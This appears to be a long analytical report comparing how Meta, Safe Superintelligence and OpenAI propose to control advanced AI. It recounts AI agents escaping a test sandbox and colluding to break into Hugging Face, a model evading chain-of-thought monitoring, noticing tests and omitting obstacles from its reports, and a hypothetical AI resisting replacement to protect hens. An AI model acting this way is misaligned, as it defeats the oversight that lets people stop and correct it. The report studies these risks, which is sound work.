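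There are good reasons to let individual users direct superintelligence. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would still be dangerous if the owner were a dictator, and limits on what the system does by itself wouldn't help much. Individual freedom also matters for its own sake, and most people would rather not have a company decide what a good life is for them.

But the lawyer is a favourable example. In court the two sides take turns in front of a judge, and each can answer the other's arguments. A thousand people whose agents are designing vaccines can't offset the harm from one person whose agent has helped him make a new virus, because the vaccines arrive after people have fallen ill. Zuckerberg wants developers to keep reducing biological risks in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. He adds that the strategy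 should change if harmful examples appear. That works for harms that start small, but the first engineered epidemic might be large from the start.

Agents directed by different users can also cause harm that nobody intended. Suppose a rumour goes around a town that petrol is running short, and thousands of drivers tell their agents to keep the tank full. Within minutes the agents send drivers to every station with fuel, and by noon the ambulances can't fill up. Every agent has done what its user wanted, and no driver could have prevented the shortage by giving his own agent a different instruction. Somebody, probably Meta or the government, would have to restrain all the agents at once, but Zuckerberg's whole argument is that neither should have too much power.

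The agents might not check one another. If billions of them run on a few Meta models, they could share the same faults. Zuckerberg partly acknowledges this, saying the balance would be better with several developers whose models have different values. But agents may also cooperate, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds power, when people also have to be able to control the systems.

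He answers that people won't adopt agents they don't trust. He argues that once billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Muse is an early reason to doubt this. According to the Indian Express report, about 1.8 million people were using it every day by October 2026, despite the problems with privacy and permission. People often use products they don't fully trust. They also can't scrutinise agent behaviour that is hidden from them, and an agent could please all its users while harming everybody else.

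### The exception for self-improving systems

Zuckerberg makes one large exception to direction by users, for AI that improves itself. He thinks that any developer that doesn't let its AI spend substantial computing capacity on improving itself will fall behind. Such an AI, he writes, is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", and he doesn't consider this inherently harmful as long as people keep the balance of power. The exception matters because a system that keeps improving itself is the most likely to become a superintelligence in the full sense. Suleyman wants to rule out both self-improvement and self-chosen goals.

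Meta's safeguard is to commit the "significant majority" of its computing capacity to people's own goals. Zuckerberg also wants developers to watch self-improving systems carefully and coordinate if they see signs of harm. The capacity commitment is measurable, but it may not keep most of the intelligence working for users. Zuckerberg suggests that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of the same electricity. If Meta gave users 90 units of capacity and the self-improving system 10, a hundredfold gain would let those 10 units do the work of 1,000, about eleven times what the users have.

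Meta could restore the balance by passing the improvement on to users' agents. Those agents would then run on designs from a system that had been pursuing its own goals, and people would need a way to check the designs. Zuckerberg says he wants people to direct most of the intelligence, but a promise about computing capacity doesn't guarantee that.

### Open weights and the releases so far

The letter's caution about open source was a change of emphasis for Zuckerberg rather than a complete reversal. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, compared it with a 2024 post in which Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". But Zuckerberg had also said in 2024 that a big enough change in capabilities might make it unsafe to open a model.

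The main reason for caution is that, as with the weights Microsoft licenses, the developer can't switch off copies that other people run or stop those people from training the safeguards away. Publishing weights gives up more control than licensing them, because anyone can download a copy. Meta can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

Meta's releases have so far mostly matched the letter's caution. When it released Muse Spark, the first model developed under Wang, in April 2026, it didn't release the weights. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta said it had tested Muse Spark before and after adding safeguards, and that the model wasn't autonomous enough to become difficult to control. It also promised to apply the same standards to open and closed releases.

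On 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with open weights. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters and its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Meta made it by distillation, training the small model to imitate the outputs of Muse Spark. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*, Meta says the model falls below the company's definition of frontier AI and rates the model's catastrophic risks as moderate or lower.

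*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta also intended to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It isn't clear whether Meta has done so. Meta released the stronger Muse Wonder models in October, and customers use them through Meta's own services.

Copies of Glimmer are already spreading. For instance, a user called arpecious has posted a model under a new name, *Optime 30B*, with Glimmer's documentation attached. The licence allows this, and nothing suggests that the model is harmful, but if Meta found a serious fault in Glimmer, it could not reach everyone running a copy.

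Open weights also give users more control than Muse does. If Tomás ran Glimmer on his laptop, his messages could stay there and Meta couldn't change how his agent behaved. Zuckerberg adds that open models help defenders, and says that companies handling incidents like the one at Hugging Face used them to fix weaknesses. For a small model, these benefits seem to outweigh being unable to recall it. Releasing the weights of a superintelligence would give users the most freedom, but nobody could withdraw the system if it turned out to be dangerous.

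### The framework for frontier risks

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, is the company's policy on when a model is too dangerous to build or release. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could significantly affect the world.

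Meta first rates a model without its safeguards by how much it could contribute to certain catastrophic scenarios, such as a small group with little training making a known biological weapon.

| Rating | What it means | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model couldn't contribute substantially to any of the scenarios | Meta may release it |
| High | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to one | Meta releases it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
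| Critical | Continuing to develop the model could contribute substantially to one, or releasing it could make one possible in a way nothing else does and Meta can't reduce that risk | Meta continues development only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

For example, Meta couldn't rule out a high risk rating for chemical and biological misuse of its Muse Wonder models. It then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and released the models. However, outsiders could use them before they could read the full report, which was to include additional safety evaluations.

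For its cybersecurity rating, a model gets ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If its success rate is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it high and moves on to harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic company network.

Meta gives an illustrative standard for safeguards against biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40 per cent of the time when the questioner uses known tricks to get past its training. Meta also uses other tests and says it may raise the standard for more capable models, but 40 per cent seems low for a risk the company calls catastrophic.

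Meta's framework is clearer about internal use than Microsoft's, which refers to losing control of a model "when deployed". Meta says loss of control may be about as likely with a model used only inside the company as with a released one. It also promises to publish a description of how its models should behave, including accepting shutdown, and to test whether the models follow it. This partly answers the question of who can stop a system, which Zuckerberg left out of the letter.

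Meta's commitment to stop development has become less explicit. In an earlier version, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and the company couldn't reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The corresponding sentence in the second version omits those words. Meta still says it will continue only if safeguards bring the risk down, so it could still pause development in practice.

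Under the framework, each release needs approval from Wang, the chief AI officer, or from the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him. Wang also leads the work on new models, so the person who approves a model may be the one who most wants to release it. In August Zuckerberg said that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. That would be a useful check, although Zuckerberg controls the company they oversee.

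The framework also leaves out harms that build up gradually. It covers only outcomes whose effects are immediate or can't be remedied, and Meta says other processes deal with the rest. If millions of agents slowly drew people into spending their evenings on Instagram, the framework wouldn't apply.

### The test incident and the Muse delay

In 2026 one of Meta's models entered another company's systems during outside testing. The incident became public on 5 August, five days before Zuckerberg's essay. In the essay, he mentioned the break-in at Hugging Face but not the one involving Meta's model. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quoted a response from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Citing recent incidents of this kind, Aguirre asked what made Meta think that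 "they — or anyone" could control something far more capable.

One incident in testing doesn't show that Muse would do the same in ordinary use, and tests are partly meant to find dangerous behaviour. But a promise that users will direct their own agents gives no protection during testing, when a model has no ordinary users and safety depends on the developer and the testers.

The other event was Meta's delay in releasing Muse. On 15 September, a week after the release, Zuckerberg said that Meta had held it back for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he used the delay as an example of companies taking care in their own interest, because they can face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm. The Indian Express report supports the basic claim, with Meta's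 vice-president of AI products, Vishal Shah, saying that the company had a version it could have released by about April but spent months on its safety features.

Accounts differ on why Meta ended the delay. Three unnamed people with knowledge of an August meeting told the reporters that Zuckerberg was worried about Instinct, a 14-person start-up whose agent was becoming popular, and said Muse was ready to release despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew of safety concerns from recent tests, including the changed password. A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct was the reason. If the unnamed sources are right, Meta was willing to hold back a nearly finished product for months, but became less willing as a competitor's agent gained users.

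## Safe Superintelligence Inc.: control through freedom from commercial pressure

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has never sold anything, so it has no users to lose to a start-up like Instinct. Its founders present this as a safety advantage. They wanted a company that would never have to weigh a rival's progress against safety, as Meta reportedly did with Muse.

### The founding statement

Sutskever announced SSI on 19 June 2024. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever had nearly brought down Altman in a failed revolt at OpenAI the previous November. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI's shift towards products after ChatGPT had left Sutskever's team with fewer resources to study the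 risks of advanced AI. This probably explains much of how he designed the new company.

SSI's *Superintelligence is within reach*, a founders' statement of just over 200 words, makes two separate claims. The technical claim is that SSI will work on safety and capabilities "in tandem", advancing capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The institutional claim is that SSI will have no product cycles to distract it, and that its business model will protect safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures".

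Either claim could be true without the other, because a laboratory might never find out how to make a superintelligence safe even if it has no customers, or might find a method while serving millions. Neither claim covers who would direct SSI's superintelligence or who could stop it.

### What it would mean for safety to stay ahead

A carmaker can easily keep safety ahead of speed. It measures the car's top speed and the highest speed from which the brakes can stop it in time, and it doesn't fit a bigger engine until the brakes are ready. AI developers have many tests of capability but no equivalent measure of safety. The closest thing would be a rule that links capability to safety. For example, SSI could promise not to train a model that is good at finding software weaknesses until it had shown that its test computers could contain it. Meta's framework has roughly similar rules.

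SSI doesn't appear to have published any such rule, or any measure, method or evaluation of safety. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an August report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, noted that the company had published no research results in two years. When SSI launched, Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research, complained that nobody could "meaningfully describe what 'Safe Superintelligence' actually means". That complaint still seems fair. SSI may well have good internal measures, but nobody outside can tell whether safety is ahead of capabilities, or whether the company has ever slowed its capabilities work to keep safety ahead.

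There is a reasonable argument that safety and capability go together. Sutskever gave the fullest version on 25 November 2025 in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks the most basic weakness of current models is that they are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He suggested that this may also be why alignment is hard, because it leaves models with a fragile grasp of human values and a fragile ability to act on them. If SSI learned to make models generalise as reliably as people do, the models would be more capable, and a model that had learned not to deceive customers might also not deceive auditors.

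But a model can also generalise the wrong goal reliably, and generalising better would then make it more dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* that a model can become very good at achieving a goal and "still act in ways that go against what the person intended". Sutskever said that questions about what much better generalisation would do were "still unanswerable".

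The technical claim also makes SSI harder to check. If safety and capability come out of the same research, publishing the safety work could reveal the capability work. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about why people learn so well, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. Competition therefore already affects at least what SSI is willing to publish.

### Investors in a company with no product

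SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to a timeline by the forecasting company FutureSearch. In 2025 it raised about $2 billion more. The Wall Street Journal's sources put its valuation at $30 billion and its staff at about 20, or about $1.5 billion per employee. Later reports gave the valuation as $32 billion.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, invested in SSI in July 2026. It didn't disclose the amount, but it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* cites Reuters and Bloomberg reports of roughly $5 billion. The Economist, as cited by Singh, put SSI's total funding at $8 billion. In August 2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported total funding of $7 billion and more than 50 employees.

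Having no product removes some kinds of pressure. SSI has no launch dates to meet and no customers to lose. Having no product also saves money. Sutskever argued that other companies use much of their computing power to serve users and much of their research to develop product features, so SSI's research budget is closer to theirs than total budgets suggest. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total.

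However, SSI's investors have paid for a future product. Investors who buy shares at a $32 billion valuation make money only if the company's value rises. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever replied that it was just doing research for now and that the answer would "reveal itself". His reputation presumably lets him choose patient investors, and the founding statement promises protection only from short-term pressure.

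Long-term pressure could be worse for a company like SSI. The Business Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in new funding at US$1.4 trillion value* reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet its internal safety standards. OpenAI could afford this partly because it had other models to sell. If SSI builds one product and finds that it isn't safe enough, withholding it could leave its investors with nothing.

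OpenAI has products, but in the same article Altman made a version of SSI's argument. He said he wanted to make some of OpenAI's decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". He seems to agree with SSI's founders that the wrong kind of investor can push a developer into bad decisions, though he was also trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors.

### Nvidia's investment and the model that didn't appear

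Nvidia (2026) and SSI announced a partnership on 27 July 2026 that was to give SSI about ten times as much computing power. According to it-daily, SSI plans to reach that level within a year. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. The companies described the research as a route to "powerful and robustly aligned" AI, but gave no evidence about the alignment. Since SSI has promised to keep safety ahead, it could reasonably be asked to show that safety is ahead before it scales up.

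Nvidia got what the announcement calls "rare access" to SSI's research before investing. This is the only known case of an outside company looking closely at the work, but Nvidia isn't neutral, because it sells the chips that SSI will use. Globes expects SSI to return the investment by buying them.

A few days later, in early August, Gavin Baker, founder of Atreides Management, an SSI investor, told a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, posted that he had been given access to the most important new model of the year. He didn't name it, and the suggestion that it was SSI's was speculation. Globes also reported, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch.

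SSI doesn't appear to have released a model since. So if investors did press for a quick release, Sutskever seems to have resisted them, although the model may not have been ready or there may have been no such plan. FutureSearch estimates a 42 per cent chance that the company will have made nothing public by the end of 2028.

### Meta's offer and Gross's departure

In 2025, while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, Meta offered to buy the whole company. Sutskever told Patel that he had refused, but that Gross, then chief executive, "in some sense said yes". Gross went to Meta and Sutskever took over his job. Sutskever said that the move gave Gross a lot of money he could use soon, and that nobody else from SSI joined Meta. Patel had suggested a less flattering explanation, that a chief executive would hardly leave a company that was making many breakthroughs. Sutskever's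 account is only one side of the story and doesn't settle why Gross left.

Sutskever's refusal to sell is the best evidence for SSI's promise. He turned down a very large sum to keep SSI's research out of a company with billions of users and an advertising business. His decision protected SSI, but it isn't publicly known what would protect the company if he changed his mind or left.

Gross's departure shows that SSI still faces pressure even without products. A researcher there may own shares worth a fortune on paper, but she can't easily turn them into cash until the company sells something or somebody buys it. If a rival offers her money now, the long wait for a product gives her one more reason to accept.

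### Sutskever's change of mind about release

SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it aims to build superintelligence without first selling weaker systems. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever said "Maybe" and gave two reasons it might change. The first was that superintelligence could take a long time. He forecast 5 to 20 years for AI that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people. The second was that he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

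He said that over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. Eight months later, in the Nvidia announcement, the company still called itself "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab".

Sutskever also imagined superintelligence as something like a very bright 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet but can learn any job. People would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would keep learning at work. In his view, even a straight shot would therefore involve a gradual release.

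This makes it harder to keep safety ahead. Suppose SSI tests such a system in March and a law firm then puts it to work. By October the system has spent seven months learning from the firm's lawyers, including one who hides documents from opposing counsel. The March tests didn't cover anything it learned from him. SSI would have to show either that its system can't pick up bad habits or that somebody would notice if it did.

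The model in the August rumours supposedly worked in a similar way, by changing its own weights as it read. The Hebrew version of Globes' report, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, says that earlier attempts at this kind of learning had caused models to lose information or safety restraints, and that SSI is believed to have solved the problem. No public evidence confirms or refutes this.

### AI that cares about sentient life

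Sutskever told Patel that companies should try to build AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". Sentient beings are those that can feel, such as people and many animals. He thinks this might be easier than making AI care only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. People seem to understand others using the same parts of the brain they use to understand themselves, and he believes that empathy, including empathy for animals, comes from this.

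Making an AI care about sentient life is a very different aim from making it obedient. Suppose an egg farmer tells an AI to fit 40,000 hens into a shed built for 30,000. An obedient AI would plan how to fit the cages in. An AI that cares about sentient life would have to consider the hens and might refuse, and many people would like it better for refusing. But if the farmer then decided to replace it with a more obedient system, it would have a reason to resist, because the hens would suffer if it were replaced. Caring about the right things could make an AI less willing to accept correction, and accepting correction is a large part of human control.

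Patel raised the further problem that if AI systems are sentient, there could eventually be trillions of them, and humans would be a tiny fraction of the beings such an AI cared about. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. He suggested that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but said he wasn't sure how to do it. Later in the interview, he described the goal more loosely, as AI that cares for sentient life, cares for people, is democratic, or is some combination of these.

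Safe Superintelligence disagrees considerably with the other companies. Microsoft's draft Code requires its models to accept shutdown and treats them as not conscious. Meta wants each person to have an agent that follows that person's goals. Sutskever considered a similar arrangement and worried that people would stop taking part themselves and would just read their AI's reports on what it had earned and argued for on their behalf, then tell it to keep going. His own answer was for people to become partly AI through brain implants, though he said he didn't like that either.

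### One late release or many early ones

The argument for a single late release is mostly about competition. Sutskever said that having to keep up with rivals forces a company in the market into difficult trade-offs. He also pointed out that when one company shows a new kind of AI, others learn that it is possible and start trying to build it, even if they don't know how it works. A company that releases a system every few months to learn about safety may therefore be speeding up everyone else.

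The argument for releasing early and often is that people are bad at finding faults just by thinking about them. Patel compared AI with aircraft and the Linux operating system, which both became safer mainly because people used them, saw them fail and fixed the faults. Meta's Muse is a small example, since an outside researcher found its security flaw after the release. Sutskever added that almost nobody, including most people in the field, can imagine a much more powerful AI without seeing it. He predicted that companies and governments would become more careful once they had seen one.

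Events in the summer of 2026 partly support his view. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some development for two weeks, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that safety "has to become our top priority". But those models were still in testing, and people learned from them because the incident became public, which didn't require a product. SSI could publish its models' failures without selling the models, and FutureSearch notes that Sutskever has left open the option of publishing safety work while keeping the main research private.

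Early release seems the better policy while systems are weak enough for their failures to be survivable, provided the developer stops to fix problems between releases. With a single late release, the public first encounters the system's faults when it is most powerful. But the aircraft comparison becomes less reassuring as systems improve, because investigators can study a crash only if the damage has ended.

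Even if SSI releases nothing, people outside the company depend on how well it isolates the models it is testing. SSI is careful about its secrets. According to JNS, job candidates must leave their phones in a Faraday cage, a container that blocks wireless signals, before entering its offices. But SSI has published nothing comparable about how it isolates its models.

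## OpenAI: control through staged release, testing and oversight

OpenAI has written at length about how it isolates models during testing. It wrote much of this after some of those models got out of isolation in July 2026. More evidence exists about OpenAI's promise of staged release, testing and oversight than about the other three companies' promises, because OpenAI has had serious failures and published a fair amount about them.

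### What OpenAI has promised since 2018

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 was mostly about competition. The company feared that the last stage of work on AGI would turn into a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter contained little about how people would control an AGI once it was built.

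In 2023 OpenAI wrote about control directly in *Governance of superintelligence*. It said that decisions about the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight" and that people around the world should democratically set the bounds, within which individual users would have a lot of control. OpenAI admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this kind of democratic oversight.

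In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research programme led by Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike. OpenAI said that nobody had a way to steer or control a superintelligent AI, and it gave the programme four years to solve the main technical problems. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to work on alignment. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, which would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left, less than a year after announcing the programme. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

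In his 2025 essays, Altman put more weight on release. In *Reflections* (January), he wrote that the best way to make an AI system safe was to release it gradually, so that society could adapt and OpenAI could learn from experience. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June), he wrote that developers should first solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it.

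In November 2025 OpenAI published a statement on AI progress. Rediff (2025) reported that the company stressed studying safety and alignment empirically to inform global decisions. The statement also said that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. Like Microsoft's phrase "when deployed", this condition does not cover training and testing. By June 2026 OpenAI was using broader language, writing in *Built for broad benefit* that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control".

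On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said that people were still setting its research priorities, but this statement does not commit the company to keeping them in that role in 2028.

Like Microsoft, OpenAI has a document on how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October the company reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent. The new version requires models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, not just follow instructions literally. OpenAI said its current models don't fully reflect it.

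### Thresholds and the safeguards tied to them

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The company published the first version in December 2023 and called the framework a "living document" in its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). The framework sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

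OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to develop a model that reaches the High capability threshold, but not to deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards must also sufficiently minimize that risk during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

People at OpenAI have to decide whether safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions. As at Meta, the executives who judge whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

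GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in any of these areas. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said that Astra met the threshold.

A model qualifies as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100 per cent on one public test of such skills, but OpenAI worried that its training data had included some of the material. The company built another test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra used two further flaws that nobody had known about. Outside the benchmarks, experts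 tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it got past the protections of both.

OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it confirmed Astra's Critical rating. This seems right, because if the company had waited for proof, it would have been developing a Critical model under ordinary precautions for most of August.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that revises its thresholds just as its models reach them may be replacing rules that turned out to be vague, or loosening rules that have become burdensome. Comparing the two texts would show which, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new one yet.

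### Who could use Astra

OpenAI stages its releases partly by bringing out a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and partly by restricting who can use each model's riskiest abilities.

When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, most users got a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers could use Astra for this work, and OpenAI planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. It also applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered higher risk.

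In a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra still did not refuse about one attempt in twelve, and an attacker can try repeatedly. OpenAI therefore also runs separate software that looks for abuse, and it warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

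Access then widened fairly quickly. Later in September, OpenAI released cheaper models trained by similar methods, described in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. It introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page. By the start of December, Amazon was offering eligible customers up to $25 million in credits to use OpenAI's cyber models, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

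Faster access helps defenders, who have to fix flaws before attackers find them. But staging makes a release safer only if OpenAI learns something at each stage and would narrow access again if it found problems. Otherwise, staging would give the company little more than some time to prepare.

### Monitoring models' reasoning

Monitors can catch trouble early by reading a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. For example, if a model writes that it is going to cheat on a test, a monitor can stop it before it does. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

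Before the July break-in, OpenAI didn't monitor every training or test job in which a model used tools. It concentrated on employees' use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI has since extended the monitoring in several layers. Software checks a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators can go through the whole record and decide whether a person needs to step in.

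This is expensive, requiring about 20 per cent more computing according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room to stop research models. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the research team hasn't built its own stop button. Neither Microsoft nor Meta seems to have published anything as specific about how fast it could stop a system.

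Monitoring of this kind works less well if models reveal less. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, a document that reports a model's test results. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the card, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests, showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz thinks reading the chain of thought will soon be of little use where it matters most, although he concedes that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular escape attempts.

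OpenAI wrote that same month that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but harder to oversee by at least one measure, and OpenAI released it with heavier monitoring. That monitoring may well be enough for this model, but if each generation is a little harder to read than the last, adding monitors will eventually stop helping.

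A change in how OpenAI designs its models may make this worse. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reported that the new design lets a model think for longer before it writes each piece of its chain of thought, which may leave less for a monitor to read. Three safety researchers had raised concerns inside the company about designs that would make models harder to understand. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI fired all three, who had also been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, around the start of October.

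OpenAI said the dismissed researchers had violated its policies on sensitive information. Its statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns". The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the only reason anyone gave him was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had invited to investigate the break-in. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who notices that a monitor has stopped working now has some reason to be careful about whom she tells.

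### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

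An engineer making a safety case for a lift might claim that the car won't fall with people inside. She would argue that any one of the cables can hold a full car and that the brakes would grip the rails if all the cables snapped, and she would give test results for each step. The format is useful because a sceptic can see what the claim depends on and ask, for instance, whether anyone has tested the brakes after ten years of rust.

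OpenAI might argue that a model in training can't leave its sandbox, the closed computing environment it works in, and that if it did, a monitor would detect the escape and somebody would stop the run before the model did serious harm. If OpenAI had had to write this argument down in June 2026, it would have needed evidence that the monitor covered every run, and somebody would probably have found out that it didn't.

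A model changes throughout its training, so a safety case that was sound when written may soon rest on tests of a version that no longer exists. OpenAI acknowledges part of this difficulty, saying that new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, and it treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star". In November it said it had introduced them as a process. It doesn't appear to have published a complete one for any training run, so outsiders can't yet judge how good the arguments are.

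### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models also broke into four other services, which it didn't name. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

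OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. None of the models involved was due for release, so staged release offered no protection against the harm, which happened before the first stage.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. For nine days after the attack began, the only people who could switch the agents off apparently didn't know they needed to. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

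The Preparedness Framework wouldn't have helped much either. Its requirement for safeguards during development applies once OpenAI rates a model Critical, and OpenAI hadn't given that rating to any of the models in the attack. Astra, the first model to receive it, wasn't involved.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was using at the time for released models would have prevented the break-in. This is reassuring about customers' use of its models, but it also means that the agents had weaker safeguards in the laboratory than they would have had after release. Testers often have to switch some safeguards off to find out the most a model can do. When they do, the sandbox has to be stronger than usual, but the one used in July was not.

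OpenAI now says it trains frontier models without live internet access. During training, when it is least sure of a model's goals, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It relies more on alignment once employees or customers are using the model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, but the July incident was clearly not the only one.

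### Work that OpenAI stopped

In the months after the break-in, OpenAI stopped or held back four pieces of work.

| What OpenAI stopped | Its reason | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned frontier training run | The same | Until 28 August |
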